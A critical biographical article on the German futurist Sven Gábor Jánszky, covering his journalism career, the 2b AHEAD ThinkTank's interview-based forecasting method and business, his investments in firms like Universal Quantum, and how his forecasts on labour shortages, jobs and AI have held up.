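# Sven Gábor Jánszky: journalist, futurist and founder of the 2b AHEAD ThinkTank

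## Who is Sven Gábor Jánszky, and how did a journalist become a futurist?

Sven Gábor Jánszky (born 1973) is a German futurist, author and keynote speaker. He began as a journalist and also started a media policy consultancy. He founded the 2b AHEAD ThinkTank in Leipzig, which sells forecasts, strategy advice and events. It is a commercial firm, not a public research institute. His best-known books describe life and work in 2020, 2025 and 2030, and another, *Rulebreaker*, is about people who win markets by breaking an industry's rules. *2030 So arbeiten wir in der Zukunft*, his set of slides for the IT firm Bechtle, lists the ThinkTank alongside a ventures company, two Rulebreaker firms and investment funds.

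German companies know Jánszky mainly as a speaker. In *2030*, an undated handout for people who had just heard him speak, he counts more than 800 keynotes before 300,000 managers. recomm's *Sven Gábor Jánszky*, an event profile that credits his speaker agency, gives lower figures of 600 keynotes and 180,000 people. The profile appears to be the more recent source, since it mentions a lecture series he has presented since 2021, while the handout looks ahead "ten years" to 2030 and so probably dates from about 2020. The profile therefore probably repeats outdated figures, but there is no outside count to check either source against.

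Other signs of his standing also need careful reading. Expert Marketplace's *Sven Gábor Jánszky*, a booking profile, lists BMW, Deutsche Bahn, Lufthansa, SAP and Vodafone among his references but does not describe his work for them. It also lists four "5 Star Speaker Awards" between 2010 and 2014. His agency is called 5 Sterne Redner ("5-star speakers"), so the awards are weak evidence of what anyone outside the agency thought of him. Newspapers and broadcasters do seem to have used him as an expert. Unternehmertag, a business event that hosted him in 2013, names *Handelsblatt*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the television news programme *Tagesthemen*. But reporters can interview him about the future without researching him, and no independent portrait of him in the Leipzig or national press has come to light. The following account therefore relies heavily on Jánszky, his agency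 and the people who book him.

### Futures research and trend research

Futures research (German *Zukunftsforschung*, also called futurology or futures studies) is the study of possible and likely futures using stated methods. The Belgrade communication researcher Bojić (2026), in *Ljubiša Bojić*, dates the academic field to the middle of the 20th century, when Ossip K. Flechtheim brought the term into scholarly debate. Nuclear energy, the space race and automation had made people wonder what world their descendants would inherit. Hernandez (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, an interview with the physician and futurist Bertalan Meskó, names three typical tools. Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of change. Scenario analysis works out several futures side by side. Backcasting starts from a described future and works backwards to the steps needed now. On this view, futurists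 try less to predict what will happen than to explore what could happen and ask which of those futures people want.

Commercial trend research uses the same tools but serves different customers. Companies pay for studies they can act on, so these studies tend to describe one likely future rather than several possible ones. The firm selling a study also has no duty to publish its data, whereas academic researchers have to open their work to criticism from other researchers. The two fields are not strictly separate, though. Professors take on consulting work, consultancies publish studies, and anyone in Germany may use the title *Zukunftsforscher*.

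Jánszky describes his work in academic terms. In Wagner's *A look into the future*, an interview about the world of 2032, he calls futures research "a serious scientific discipline" and points out that people can take degrees and doctorates in it. The work he then describes is closer to commercial futures research. He interviews powerful decision-makers and makes forecasts for roughly the next ten years, aiming to find "the likeliest picture of the future". At a 2023 business event, he told the audience that "there is no truth in futures research", only forecasts, as reported in Swisscom's *Sven Gábor Jánszky, futurologist, on strategies for CEOs*.

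The labels for him have also varied, but this is not evidence that he changed profession. Hosts in 2010 and 2013 introduced him as a trend researcher. The handout uses *Zukunftsforscher* throughout, and Wagner's interview has "futurist" at the top and "trend researcher" in the biographical note at the end.

### Training and the ARD post

The only detail the profiles give about his education is recomm's description of him as a "trained journalist". None names a subject, a university or a degree. The phrase could mean several things in Germany, where journalists may train through a newsroom traineeship (a *Volontariat*, usually up to two years), a journalism school or a university course, and many combine these routes.

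According to the same sentence of the profile, he "became the youngest head of news at ARD at the age of 23", which would be 1996 or 1997, since he was born in 1973. ARD is the association of Germany's regional public broadcasters, and each member has its own stations and newsrooms, so the title doesn't make clear which newsroom he led. mediadb.eu (2024), a database of media companies, ranks ARD as the largest public broadcaster in the world, ahead of the BBC, but notes that people inside ARD dispute whether this merger of regional broadcasters counts as a company.

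At 23, Jánszky probably ran the news desk of one station, perhaps a radio station for young listeners, at one of the regional member broadcasters. He is much less likely to have been in charge of the national television news, since such an extraordinary appointment would probably have left traces. The broadcaster may have been Mitteldeutscher Rundfunk, which has its headquarters in Leipzig, where he later built his company. This is a guess, because the profile names neither the station nor the year.

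To establish that he was the "youngest", someone would have had to compare the ages of news chiefs across all ARD member stations, either at that moment or over ARD's whole history. The profile refers to no such comparison.

The only source for the claim is this promotional text, which is weak evidence. The lack of other sources doesn't suggest the claim is false, because an editorial post from the 1990s is unlikely to appear on today's web. It could be checked in the broadcasters' staff records and newspaper archives from the time. Jánszky probably held a senior news job at an ARD station when he was very young, but the superlative remains unverified.

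### From media consultancy to future congress

According to Unternehmertag, Jánszky also founded MDKK, a "media policy consultancy". He may have run it between his work as a journalist and the ThinkTank, or alongside one of them. No other profile mentions the firm, and Unternehmertag doesn't give its founding date, its clients or what the letters stand for. Its description does show that he advised organisations before, or at least apart from, his career as a futurist. As late as 2013, the event billed him as "Journalist, trendscout" and head of 2b AHEAD, in that order.

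There is no record, at least in his own words, of why he turned to the future as a subject, but the change from journalism was smaller than it looks. He and his staff base the institute's forecasts on interviews, asking heads of strategy and technology what they are planning and combining the answers. *Futurologist Sven Gabor Janszky*, from his agency 5 Sterne Redner, credits him with more than 1,500 such conversations. News journalists do much the same work when they find well-placed people, get them to talk and turn the result into a story for non-specialists.

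Matthias Horx, probably the best-known futurist in the German-speaking countries, moved from journalism to futurism before Jánszky did. According to the Bundesbank's *Kurzbiografie Matthias Horx*, he went on to write more than 20 books and found several futures research companies. In Germany, writing books, giving talks and running a company was already a recognisable way to earn a living as a futurist.

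Jánszky moved into futurism through the future congress (*Zukunftskongress*), a yearly meeting to which 2b AHEAD invites executives and innovation heads to discuss the next ten years. The date of the first congress is also the best clue to the institute's age, but sources disagree on that date by one year.

Counting back one congress a year from later, numbered meetings puts the first in 2002. According to 5 Sterne Redner's *„2029*, the meeting in Wolfsburg on 4 and 5 June 2019 was the 18th. Jo Lepore recorded Looking Outside's *Episode 76*, a podcast with Jánszky, at the 24th, in Leipzig in May 2025. 5 Sterne Redner's undated *Futurologist Sven G. Janszky chairs the 16th Future Congress* also fits this count. Jánszky's opening talk at that congress was to be about 2027, and since the 2019 congress looked ten years ahead to 2029, the 16th was presumably in 2017. The count rose by six between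 2019 and 2025, so the organisers did not skip a number for the pandemic.

In the handout, however, Jánszky writes that executives have met at his invitation "since 2003". A page later he writes that his institute has been doing its work for 18 years, which again points to 2002 if the handout is from 2020, as its ten-year horizon suggests, or to 2003 if it is from 2021. According to his agency's brochure notice, executives have followed his invitation "for 17 years now", and according to an older profile from recomm, also titled *Sven Gábor Jánszky*, they have met "for ten years". Neither text is dated, so they don't settle the year.

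The two years may differ because a smaller event in 2002 was later counted as the first in the series, or because someone misremembered. No press report from either year has turned up to settle this. The evidence favors 2002, because three separate notices agree on it and a running count is harder to get wrong than a remembered year. But all of these numbers come from 2b AHEAD itself, and the company may not have been legally founded in the year of its first congress.

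The earliest dated mention by an outside body is from August 2010, when the investment agency of the neighbouring state of Saxony-Anhalt introduced him as manager of the "2bAhead Think!Tank GmbH", a limited company in Leipzig. The article, Invest in Saxony-Anhalt's *Trend researcher Sven Gárbor Jánszky predicts that the world of work* (2010), already covers his views on the shortage of employees as older people retire, a subject that would make up much of his later work. He was 36 or 37 by then and, by the count above, eight or nine of his congresses had taken place. 2b AHEAD ThinkTank is still in Leipzig, and its congress programme gives an address in Spinnereistraße, in the west of the city.

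### University posts and the title of scientist

Jánszky's profiles connect him with several universities, most firmly with the Karlshochschule International University, a small private institution in Karlsruhe. The 2013 event profile and the older recomm profile both list him as teaching there on the master's course in Leadership Studies. The newer recomm profile, from 2021 or later, lists him as a member of the university's supervisory board and no longer mentions teaching. He seems to have moved from teaching to helping oversee the institution, although no source dates the change.

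The profiles are vaguer about his other posts. Unternehmertag calls him a visiting lecturer at universities in Berlin, Leipzig and Greifswald. Of these, Expert Marketplace lists only the University of Leipzig, alongside Karlshochschule. Unternehmertag does not specify which university in Berlin, and neither profile gives a department, subject or year for any of the three cities. Visiting lecturers at German universities usually teach single courses on short contracts. The job involves no research, and many lecturers are practitioners hired for their experience. He also sits on the advisory board of Management Circle AG, again with no date given.

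These posts matter because Jánszky presents himself as a scientist. In the handout he explains that some people used to have more information than everyone else, or get it sooner, and adds, "Wir Wissenschaftler nennen das die Asymmetrie der Informationen" ("we scientists call that the asymmetry of information"). The term comes from economics, and no profile mentions any training in that subject. He also insists that his forecasts are "wissenschaftliche Prognosen" (scientific forecasts), not utopian visions. Others have picked up the description. Swisscom tells its readers that "as a scientist" he works with what can be quantified, and his agency refers to "his scientific work".

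This is partly a matter of translation. *Wissenschaftler* is broader than "scientist" and includes historians, lawyers and literary scholars, so he is not claiming to be a natural scientist. But it still normally means someone with research training or a research post whose work other researchers can examine. Jánszky's documented training is in journalism, and his known university roles are in teaching and oversight. No profile mentions a doctorate or any degree in futures research.

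In his defence, Jánszky entered the field when it had hardly any standard route in, and people have come to it from many disciplines. A journalist can also learn a research method and apply it properly, and the lack of a diploma would then matter little. The claim to science therefore depends on how 2b AHEAD makes its forecasts and whether outsiders can check them.

Jánszky told the Swisscom audience, "We are not creatives or visionaries," but recomm, which promotes him, advertises "an impressive visionary" whose talks are a "fascinating mix of science fiction and strategy". When asked about ethics and humanity at the same Swisscom event, he replied, "I'm paid for probabilities, not ethics," which sounds more like a consultant than a visionary or a scholar.

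## How does 2b AHEAD make its forecasts, and how does it earn its money?

Jánszky gave Wagner his fullest account of how 2b AHEAD turns its interviews with decision-makers into forecasts:

1. The institute picks people whose decisions will influence the future more than other people's. They include heads of strategy or technology at large companies, and also politicians.
2. It interviews them in depth about what they expect.
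3. It combines their predictions into a single account.
4. It takes this account back to the same people and asks them to reassess it, if necessary more than once.
5. From the result it derives the most likely state of the world about ten years ahead.

At the Swisscom event, he described the interviews in more detail. The institute asks where and how the leading companies in a sector are investing, then works out what will follow over the next five to ten years and how this will change working life. He stops at ten years because he thinks people can already trace the consequences of some of today's decisions, but no further ahead than that.

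Steps 3 and 4 closely resemble the Delphi method, in which researchers question experts in rounds, show them the combined answers and ask them to revise their own. In a classic Delphi survey, though, the experts stay anonymous to one another, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague, and everyone rates the same written statements. The organisers can then publish how much the answers differed and whether they converged. Jánszky doesn't mention anonymity, fixed statements or a measure of disagreement. His procedure is probably best described as repeated expert interviews with Delphi-like feedback.

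Jánszky and his company publish little that would let an outsider check the results. In his accounts of the method, he never states how many people contributed to a particular forecast, what questions they answered or how many dropped out between rounds. The figure 1,500 recurs, but it describes very different samples. His agency counts 1,500 interviews, while his slides for Bechtle refer to 1,500 international chief strategy, innovation and technology officers. In its profile on the job board Fuchsjobs, *2b AHEAD ThinkTank*, the company describes a network of 1,500 innovators from German and European business whom it brings together every year.

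The institute gives away many of its studies, according to Jánszky's handout, and individual studies may describe their samples. But no record has been found of how many past forecasts came true by their predicted dates. When Swisscom asked Jánszky whether things ever moved too slowly for him, he answered that the forecasts were "on target" but gave no figure.

### Backcasting from a quantum computer in Hamburg

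Jánszky tells companies to plan backwards from the forecast. He argues that most firms choose their next step by studying their present position and their competitors, which only improves what they already do. In an interview with the consultancy Staufen AG, he said companies should ask what the value chain will look like in five or ten years, what their role in it will be, which products customers will still pay for, and which they will have to give away. The answers describe an ideal position. The company then works out the last step before reaching that position, the step before that, and so on back to the present.

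His example for Wagner was a quantum computer, a machine that uses the behaviour of very small particles to tackle some calculations that are beyond ordinary computers. He expected one in Hamburg within about five years and named train movements across Europe as a problem it could handle. A rail freight company could apply his method by picturing 2032, when computers can simulate the whole network, and deciding to sell guaranteed arrival times (the freight details are an illustration, not his). In the last six months before 2032, it would move its remaining customers to the new contracts. Before that, it would have to test its arrival forecasts on real trains, and before that, it would need people who can program the machine. The first step would therefore be to start training employees now, which is Jánszky's own advice.

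He told Staufen that a first step found this way tends to be "bigger, steeper and more ambitious" than one found by planning forwards. It also costs more if the forecast is wrong. If a company trains staff for a machine that arrives five years late, it has paid for skills it can't use. Working backwards won't reveal the delay in advance, because the method takes the end point as given.

### The case for shaping over predicting

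Kerstin Cuhls has worked since 1992 at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, a public research institute in Karlsruhe, and became known for her Delphi surveys. In her 2024 essay *Foresight statt Prognosen* ("foresight instead of forecasts"), she argues that researchers cannot predict the one future that will actually happen. Her objection applies to forecasting in general, including economic and technology forecasts, and she does not discuss Jánszky.

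The argument is that every forecast assumes certain basic structures will keep working as they did in the past, so forecasters do badly with unlikely developments and those that have left no data yet. They also struggle with people's reactions. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, modellers projected steep rises in deaths. Governments told people to stay at home, and far fewer died than the models had indicated. Cuhls considers it good that the forecasts turned out wrong. People who believe a forecast may also help to bring it about, which can explain why some studies have a high success rate.

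Cuhls wants researchers to explore several possible futures, let the people affected discuss which of them they want, and only then plan. One of her examples is a project for the European Commission during the first lockdown. The team collected information on the pandemic and other forces that might shape Europe up to 2040. It made assumptions about the uncertain ones in workshops with Commission staff, then combined these assumptions into consistent scenarios. Participants in an online Delphi survey rated separate statements about research and technology for importance and likelihood, and gave reasons that the team could include in its report. Officials then discussed what each future would mean for research policy.

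Academic foresight teams also work for clients. One client, the Commission, asked for a fifth, positive scenario because the first four looked so bleak, and the team had some trouble making it consistent.

Both approaches include backcasting, but Cuhls starts from a future that people have chosen, while Jánszky usually starts from the one he considers most likely. In the handout he writes that nobody can really influence the technological and social trends around a company, and that futurists can only forecast them. The company can choose its goal within that environment and how to reach it. This is fairly sensible for a medium-sized manufacturer, which won't start or stop the development of quantum computers, but it doesn't describe well what governments and the largest technology firms can do. It is also hard to reconcile with step 1 of his method, in which he looks for the people whose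 decisions make the future.

Cuhls thinks executives and ministries gain more from a range of options than from a single forecast. But she notes that they often find a range confusing or frustrating, and that a single forecast is easier to use when they have to decide.

### Can executives forecast their own plans?

According to Cuhls, experts often overestimate the importance of their own field, so a panel should include other groups who can correct them. Jánszky's panel seems to have few such people. The interviewees named in the Bechtle slides come from Microsoft, Google, IBM, Perplexity and other technology companies. If all of them are too optimistic about technology, sending the combined answer back to them will not remove the error, and may make them more confident because each sees that the others agree. They also have reasons to sound optimistic. For example, the head of a start-up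 who said its product would take 20 years would soon have trouble with investors.

Jánszky says these people's opinions matter because they control the money. In the slides, he contrasts "poets and thinkers" with "technology decision-makers" and asks which group determines reality. In the handout, he writes that dominant IT companies and their challengers drive trends because they "want to earn money", and that trends don't arise because people want them or because someone hopes to improve the world.

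Investment plans are better evidence than opinions, and knowing what the big firms are building helps in forecasting the next few years. But a budget shows only what a company will attempt, not whether its engineers will succeed, how long they will need or whether customers will buy the result. Executives can be wrong about all of these at once. The method should therefore work better for predicting the direction of technology than its timing, but Jánszky's forecasts usually include dates.

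### Studies, advice and the stage

According to the handout, studies describe the client's future environment, strategy advice gives the client a goal within it, and coaching accompanies the client on the way there. Free studies and talks probably bring in customers for the paid services. One passage in the slides, for example, ends with an invitation to a free webinar on a basic AI strategy. The slides also describe a 25-person health business that linked 62 AI agents in seven months and gained "500%" in customer acquisition. They don't give a baseline for the percentage or explain what 2b AHEAD contributed.

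Keynotes are the most visible product. The two published totals, 800 and 600 talks, imply averages of 375 and 300 listeners a talk, which is plausible for business events. But if both totals were correct at different times, the 200 talks between them drew 120,000 people, or 600 each, twice the earlier average. Jánszky may have moved to larger halls, or the figures may have been rounded up. Neither source lists the events, and his fees are unknown. He is not the only speaker. Wallner also gave a company talk under the 2b AHEAD name (*Werte im Wandel*, 2023).

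The future congress combines several of these businesses. 2b AHEAD ThinkTank's undated programme, which looks ahead to 2035, reserves the late-afternoon sessions on the main stage for holders of "Think Tank" and VIP tickets. Jánszky is listed as a speaker in one of them, "Investing in 2035". Xiaoxi Wei, head of X-Therma, was to explain why there would be no shortage of donor organs in ten years, and a co-founder of Kangaroo Biomedical was to talk about artificial wombs. Both companies appear in the investment portfolio of Jánszky's group. The programme identifies the two speakers by their companies but does not mention the group's investments, although Jánszky may have mentioned them on stage.

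### The group, its size and his position in it

2b AHEAD Ventures was meant to turn forecasts into companies. 5 Sterne Redner's *Opportunity for start-ups* describes it as an outside innovation lab where the ThinkTank's clients could develop new business models. In its recruitment profile on Wellfound, *2b AHEAD Ventures*, the company offers to form teams of founders and, with industry partners, provide their first capital. According to 5 Sterne Redner's *Futurologist Sven Gabor Janszky pushes blockchain technology*, Jánszky also planned to hire teams of blockchain and quantum programmers to found start-ups and advise companies. No later report shows whether he hired them.

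The Bechtle slides also show a fund management company, three funds and a firm called future.me as part of the group. The chart places 15 young companies around the funds, including developers of fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and meat substitutes. It marks one stock market flotation and three exits (sales of a stake) but gives no returns.

Jánszky's legal role at the ThinkTank in 2026 is unclear. He is listed as chairman of the ThinkTank and president of the Rulebreaker Society, while recomm calls him president of a "Rulebreaker agency" that specialises in disruptive innovation. The ThinkTank is a limited company (GmbH), so its managing directors represent it in law. "Chairman" could mean an owner, a manager or someone who mainly represents the firm in public. The commercial register and the imprint, the legal notice that German companies must put on their websites, would name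 the managing directors, but neither a current imprint nor a register entry has been found. The company was apparently still active in January 2026, when Fuchsjobs carried its advertisement for a junior AI consultant.

Jánszky, his agency and several hosts call the ThinkTank Europe's largest institute for futures or trend research, without saying whether they mean staff, revenue, studies or something else. Fuchsjobs lists the number of employees only as "small", and Wellfound lists the separate Ventures company at one to ten people. No accounts have turned up, and they might not settle the matter, because a small GmbH can publish a balance sheet without its revenue. On the present evidence the claim is advertising, and the one available clue about staff numbers counts against it, though a small firm could still be the largest if "trend research institute" covers only private consultancies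 that use the name.

### Universal Quantum and the forecast for 2026

"Trust no futurist who does not invest his own money in his own forecasts," Jánszky advises in the Bechtle slides. The idea is attractive because most futurists lose nothing when they are wrong, and one who has bought shares at least believes what he says.

It is unclear how much of the money is Jánszky's own, because funds normally invest other people's money too and no source gives his share. Pipeseed's *2b AHEAD Ventures*, an entry in an investor database, lists two joint investments with a JANSZKY GmbH in Leipzig. This suggests that he has invested through a company of his own, but the entry gives no amounts and doesn't name the company's owner.

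The best test of the advice is Universal Quantum, a company in the portfolio of Jánszky's group. Founded in 2018, it builds quantum computers from trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. In the interview with Wagner, Jánszky called the quantum computer more decisive than any other technology of the coming decade. He said that a start-up in his group had just won a government contract to build Germany's first scalable quantum computer in Hamburg by 2026, and added, "That is technologically possible, and we will do it."

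The German Aerospace Center (DLR) did award Universal Quantum the contract, through its Quantum Computing Initiative (DLR QCI), which buys prototypes from start-ups. DLR QCI's project page, *Toccata*, specifies at least 50 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and a term from 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2026. Universal Quantum has produced a processor for the project, according to a picture caption in DLR's *Quantum computer based on ion trap technology*.

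DLR QCI's *Legato* (2025) describes a follow-up project in which Universal Quantum is to join two modules of at least ten qubits each, based on the Toccata prototype. The company reports that it has already moved a qubit between two modules 2,424 times a second with almost no loss of information, an important step towards larger machines. But in December 2025 the linked computer of 20 or more qubits was still a target.

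Universal Quantum also does not appear in DLR's 2026 presentations of its other machines. DLR (2026) reported that when the federal digital minister visited the Hamburg centre in May, his hosts showed him QSea II, an ion-trap project by other companies. DLR QCI's *QCI Update 02/2026* (2026), sent out on 30 July, announced new systems on DLR's computing platform. Most were software imitations of its quantum computers, and none came from Universal Quantum.

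By 5 December 2026, five days after the scheduled end of Toccata, no notice of a handover had turned up. DLR QCI's *All tests passed* (2024) reported the acceptance of two machines with only four qubits each, so DLR is unlikely to leave a 50-qubit computer unannounced for long. However, acceptance tests can take weeks, and Universal Quantum may have published news that DLR has not repeated. Jánszky was right about the contract, but his date for the machine was probably too early.

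Other teams did build quantum computers in Germany. A 54-qubit computer began operating near Munich in 2026, according to Munich Quantum Valley's *First European quantum computer for Germany*. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Official Launch of JION Quantum Computer at Jülich* reports the launch of an ion-trap machine by eleQtron, one of the companies behind QSea II. Jánszky was therefore right about the direction of the technology, but the company he had backed seems to have fallen behind.

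Even if the machine had been delivered on time, it would have been far from capable of the uses he described. According to the Toccata page, future applications will need millions of qubits, while the contract is for 50. A company that followed his backcasting advice and trained its staff for 2026 would have prepared them for a research prototype. The Bechtle slides, probably from 2024 or 2025, give "from 2028" as the date for quantum computers to arrive. He may mean general business use rather than the Hamburg machine, but the slides don't explain the later date.

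His investment gave him a reason to express confidence in the forecast publicly, but it did not make the forecast more accurate. A start-up needs investors, customers and staff, and a speaker who tells executives that its technology will decide the next decade helps it find them. He can profit even if the forecast is wrong, by selling his stake at a higher price before the technology works. The slides list Winfried Hensinger, who runs Universal Quantum, among the decision-makers named as sources for the forecasts. Hensinger can therefore supply evidence for a forecast that his own company is supposed to fulfil, and benefit when clients believe it.

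Jánszky is open about the connection. He told Wagner that the start-up belonged to his group, though the published interview doesn't name it, and he shows the portfolio to his audiences. The investment is decent evidence that he believes in quantum computing, but a client would need a second opinion on the date and the choice of company from someone with no financial stake in the outcome. DLR had a more useful safeguard when it bought its machines. It pays its contractors only after they reach agreed milestones, according to DLR QCI's *SaxonQ delivers NV center quantum computer to the Ulm innovation center*.

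## What has he predicted in his books and talks, and how has it held up?

The Vienna publisher Goldegg brought out the first of Jánszky's four best-known books, *2020 – So leben wir in der Zukunft* ("how we will live in the future"), in 2009, and later the next two. Its trends draw on scenarios that managers developed at his congresses. According to a summary by Invest in Saxony-Anhalt, the internet would spread from computers to every object, including yoghurt pots, and goods made for one person would replace mass production. In *Arbeitswelt 2020*, Jánszky (2012) applied the same outlook to business and leadership in a 23-page chapter. The library catalogue that lists the chapter also lists a 2010 piece by Marion Weissenberger-Eibl, head of the Fraunhofer institute where Cuhls works. Its title, "Science-Fiction für den Alltag" ("science fiction for everyday life"), would fit a review of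 *2020*, but the entry doesn't say whether it is one. No newspaper review of any of the four books has been found.

*Rulebreaker* (2010), written with his colleague Stefan Jenzowsky, portrays innovators such as a shipowner who reinvented the cruise business. The book argues, as Jánszky explains in a handout, that established firms value their skills by what it took to acquire them, even when customers no longer want them, while outsiders have nothing to defend. He lists ten signs that an industry is open to attack, such as high margins for middlemen or profits that depend on knowing more than the customer.

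Much of this comes from Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*, which the handout credits but dates to 2003, six years late. The weak point is that Jánszky talked to ten people whose rule-breaking had worked. To learn whether breaking rules works, he would also have needed people who broke the same rules and went bankrupt. He writes that breakthrough innovations return more than twice as much as product improvements, but doesn't name a study. In Staufen AG's *The future is looking good*, he says about 15 percent of people are natural rule-breakers, again without a source.

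He wrote the last two books with Lothar Abicht, a researcher on work and training. The central claim of *2025 – So arbeiten wir in der Zukunft* (2013) is that Germany is heading for full employment, in which employees choose their employers. *2030 – Wie viel Mensch verträgt die Zukunft?* ("how much humanity can the future take?", 2018) follows people through one day in 2030. Its imagined technologies include an "Opa-Bot" (grandpa bot) that keeps phoning a granddaughter after her grandfather has died.

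5 Sterne Redner's *2b AHEAD ThinkTank with a new prediction on tourism* adds space tourism for wealthy customers and cryptocurrencies that travellers can spend anywhere by 2030. It also quotes Jánszky admitting that holidays are harder to forecast than technology, housing or work, because they depend on politics and security in many countries. The book therefore covers only the parts of travel he thought he could predict, a limit he rarely sets in his talks.

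Telling a forecast as a story about one day makes it vivid but hard to check. If a character owns a device, the reader learns that it exists, but not whether 5 or 90 percent of households have one. Jánszky's numerical forecasts, which he gives mostly in interviews, are easier to check.

### The 6.5 million missing workers

In his most prominent forecast, he told Wagner that the German labour market would have 6.5 million fewer people in 2025 than in 2015, leaving about 5 million jobs unfilled.

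Neither happened. By the Federal Statistical Office's count, about 43 million people worked in Germany in 2015 and about 46 million in 2025, while registered unemployment stood a little under 3 million in both years, so the labour force grew by roughly 3 million. A regular survey of employers by the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), part of the Federal Employment Agency, found about one million vacancies in mid-2025, a fifth of Jánszky's figure. Even the record, at the end of 2022, was just under two million.

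An older text shows how he arrived at his numbers. Wiesner-Hager's *Scotty, beam me into the meeting!*, an article for a maker of office furniture that probably dates from about 2015, starts from the same 6.5 million. There, however, it is the number of people who will retire over ten years minus the number of young people who will start work. Jánszky then subtracts:

- 1 million jobs lost to digitisation
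- 1.5 million qualified unemployed people who find work
- 800,000 qualified foreigners
- 800,000 part-time workers who go back to full-time

That leaves 2.4 million, so he predicted two to three million unfilled jobs. When he spoke to Wagner, probably in 2022, he presented the gap between retirements and new entrants as a fall in the whole workforce and roughly doubled the number of unfilled jobs, without explaining either change.

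The 6.5 million figure may not come from his own interviews. In 2011 the Federal Employment Agency warned that Germany could lose that many workers by 2025 if there was no immigration and no rise in the share of people who work.

Both assumptions failed. The number of foreign nationals in regular employment roughly doubled between 2015 and 2025, rising by about three million, whereas Jánszky had allowed for 800,000. More older people also stayed in work. About four in ten people aged 60 to 64 had a job in 2010, and about six in ten in 2020. Jánszky deserves credit for predicting in 2010 that people would work longer and would not mind much. But he thought Germany was more likely to keep its pensioners at work than to recruit abroad, so he underestimated immigration.

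Weak growth explains much of the shortfall in vacancies. The German economy shrank in 2023 and 2024, and companies that sell less look for fewer workers. The shortage he warned of is real in some occupations, though. *Employment in transition* (2025), a discussion of the labour market in the economics journal *Wirtschaftsdienst*, lists persistent skills shortages among the market's main tensions. Without immigration, employment would have fallen in recent years. He was badly wrong about the size of the shortage, but a care home that took his advice to prepare for one probably benefited.

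In *The Future of AI and Digitalisation*, an April 2025 interview with the German software company d.velop, Jánszky repeated his forecast of five to six million unfilled jobs but moved it to the decade to 2035. His reason was that more than twice as many people retire each year as enter work. That is roughly right for the largest year group if one counts only births, since about 1.36 million babies were born in Germany in 1964 and fewer than 700,000 in 2005. But it leaves out immigration, which was also why the first forecast failed.

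His date for the end of the shortage has moved too, in the other direction:

| Source | Probable date | Labour shortage | Computers replace human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiesner-Hager | about 2015 | 2–3 million unfilled jobs by 2025 | around 2050 |
| Jánszky's handout | about 2020 | full employment from 2025 | about 2045 |
| Wagner | about 2022 | about 5 million unfilled jobs in 2025 | no date |
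| d.velop | April 2025 | 5–6 million unfilled jobs in the decade to 2035 | too little paid work from 2035 |

In the oldest version of Jánszky's forecast, workers had 20 to 25 good years before computers replaced them. He now expects mass unemployment to begin at about the same time as the labor shortage ends. Bringing the date forward was sensible, because AI improved quickly in the ten years between the two versions, but he doesn't mention the revision in his latest interview.

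### Job nomads, telephones and gene tests

In 2010 Jánszky predicted that by 2020 only 30 to 40 percent of German employees would have permanent contracts. He expected the share of freelancers to double to 20 percent and everyone else to be "job nomads" who changed company every year or two. In 2020, fewer than one in ten employees over 25 had a fixed-term contract, and self-employment had fallen to about 9 percent of people in work. The average German employee still stays with a company for about ten years, which suggests that frequent job changes aren't the norm among people with permanent contracts either.

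About two years after that deadline, he gave Wagner almost the same proportions: 40 percent content to stay, 20 percent self-employed and 40 percent "project workers" who follow headhunters from job to job. If the earlier forecast had come true, Germany's workforce would already have been divided this way.

Jánszky's forecast about phones, also from 2010, held up better. He said that within three to five years almost all mobile phones would have internet access. By 2015 smartphones made up the great majority of new phones sold in Germany, although many older people still used simple ones. The forecast was fairly safe three years after the first iPhone, but he got the direction and timing right. The same article also included a forecast that every object would have an internet address "in a few years", but everyday items such as yoghurt pots still don't have one.

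The grandpa bot also arrived earlier than predicted. In 2024 the start-up Eternos built a talking AI replica of a terminally ill German man for his family. Its founder, Rob Locascio, appears in the Bechtle slides under "2027: Personal Artificial Intelligence". The handout lists such replicas among the most wanted technologies of 2030, but few people seem to use them so far.

Jánszky told Wagner that genetic analysis would reach the mass market within two years, personalised "medical food" in five, cell rejuvenation in ten and replacement organs in about 15, while gene repair would take another 30 years to become affordable. The Bechtle slides, made perhaps two or three years later, give two to three years for genetic analysis and repeat the other figures, although each wait should have become shorter by then. All of these technologies may have been delayed by the same amount, but he more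 likely reused the list. The handout's forecasts for 2030 also include a leftover passage, written in the future tense, about how people will shop in 2020.

### AI first as an assistant, then in charge of production

Jánszky gave his fullest account of AI in the d.velop interview. He expects it to first transform fields that depend on language, such as selling, teaching and politics, because it can already produce speech and text. He then expects models to work with molecules, starting with proteins and moving on to enzymes, and to produce completely new materials between 2030 and 2035. Researchers do use AI to design proteins and search for materials. But he lists enzymes as a step after proteins, when most enzymes are proteins. He also promises "new elements in the periodic table", which scientists make by colliding atomic nuclei, not by designing molecules.

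Jánszky expects AI's role in decisions to grow in three stages. For the next five years, AI will remain an "assistance system" and humans will decide, except in narrow cases such as self-driving cars. By 2035, people in companies will still decide, but never without a hint or an analysis from AI. Consultants will then have to advise the client's AI instead of the client's managers, so 2b AHEAD would feed its forecasts into that system. Around 2040, billions of AIs and agents could control the basic processes of the economy and society, and production would no longer need people.

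He compares AI with the pocket calculator, which teachers once protested against and everyone now carries without noticing. The comparison suits AI agents less well than an app that answers questions, because agents choose their next step and a calculator doesn't. As of December 2026, agents working alone or in large teams often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

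Twenty months into the five years Jánszky gave, his first stage is therefore only partly right. People still set the goals and answer for the results, and company boards still make the strategic decisions. But within a long task, an agent makes many choices that nobody reviews individually. Jánszky separates strategic questions, which he leaves to humans, from the control of machines. Most office work falls between the two, and agents are taking over decisions there sooner than the word "assistance" suggests.

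The Bechtle slides date the technologies year by year: "cognitive agents" in 2025, humanoid robots in 2026, personal AI in 2027, industry models in 2028 and brain-computer interfaces in 2035. The first date was good, since programmers began to use agents for everyday work in 2025. Whether the second was right depends on what he meant, because manufacturers were already selling humanoid robots before 2026, but few households or factories rely on them. Surgeons had also implanted brain-computer interfaces in patients long before he made the slides, so 2035 must refer to wider use. The slides don't define what each date means, so he could count almost any outcome as a success.

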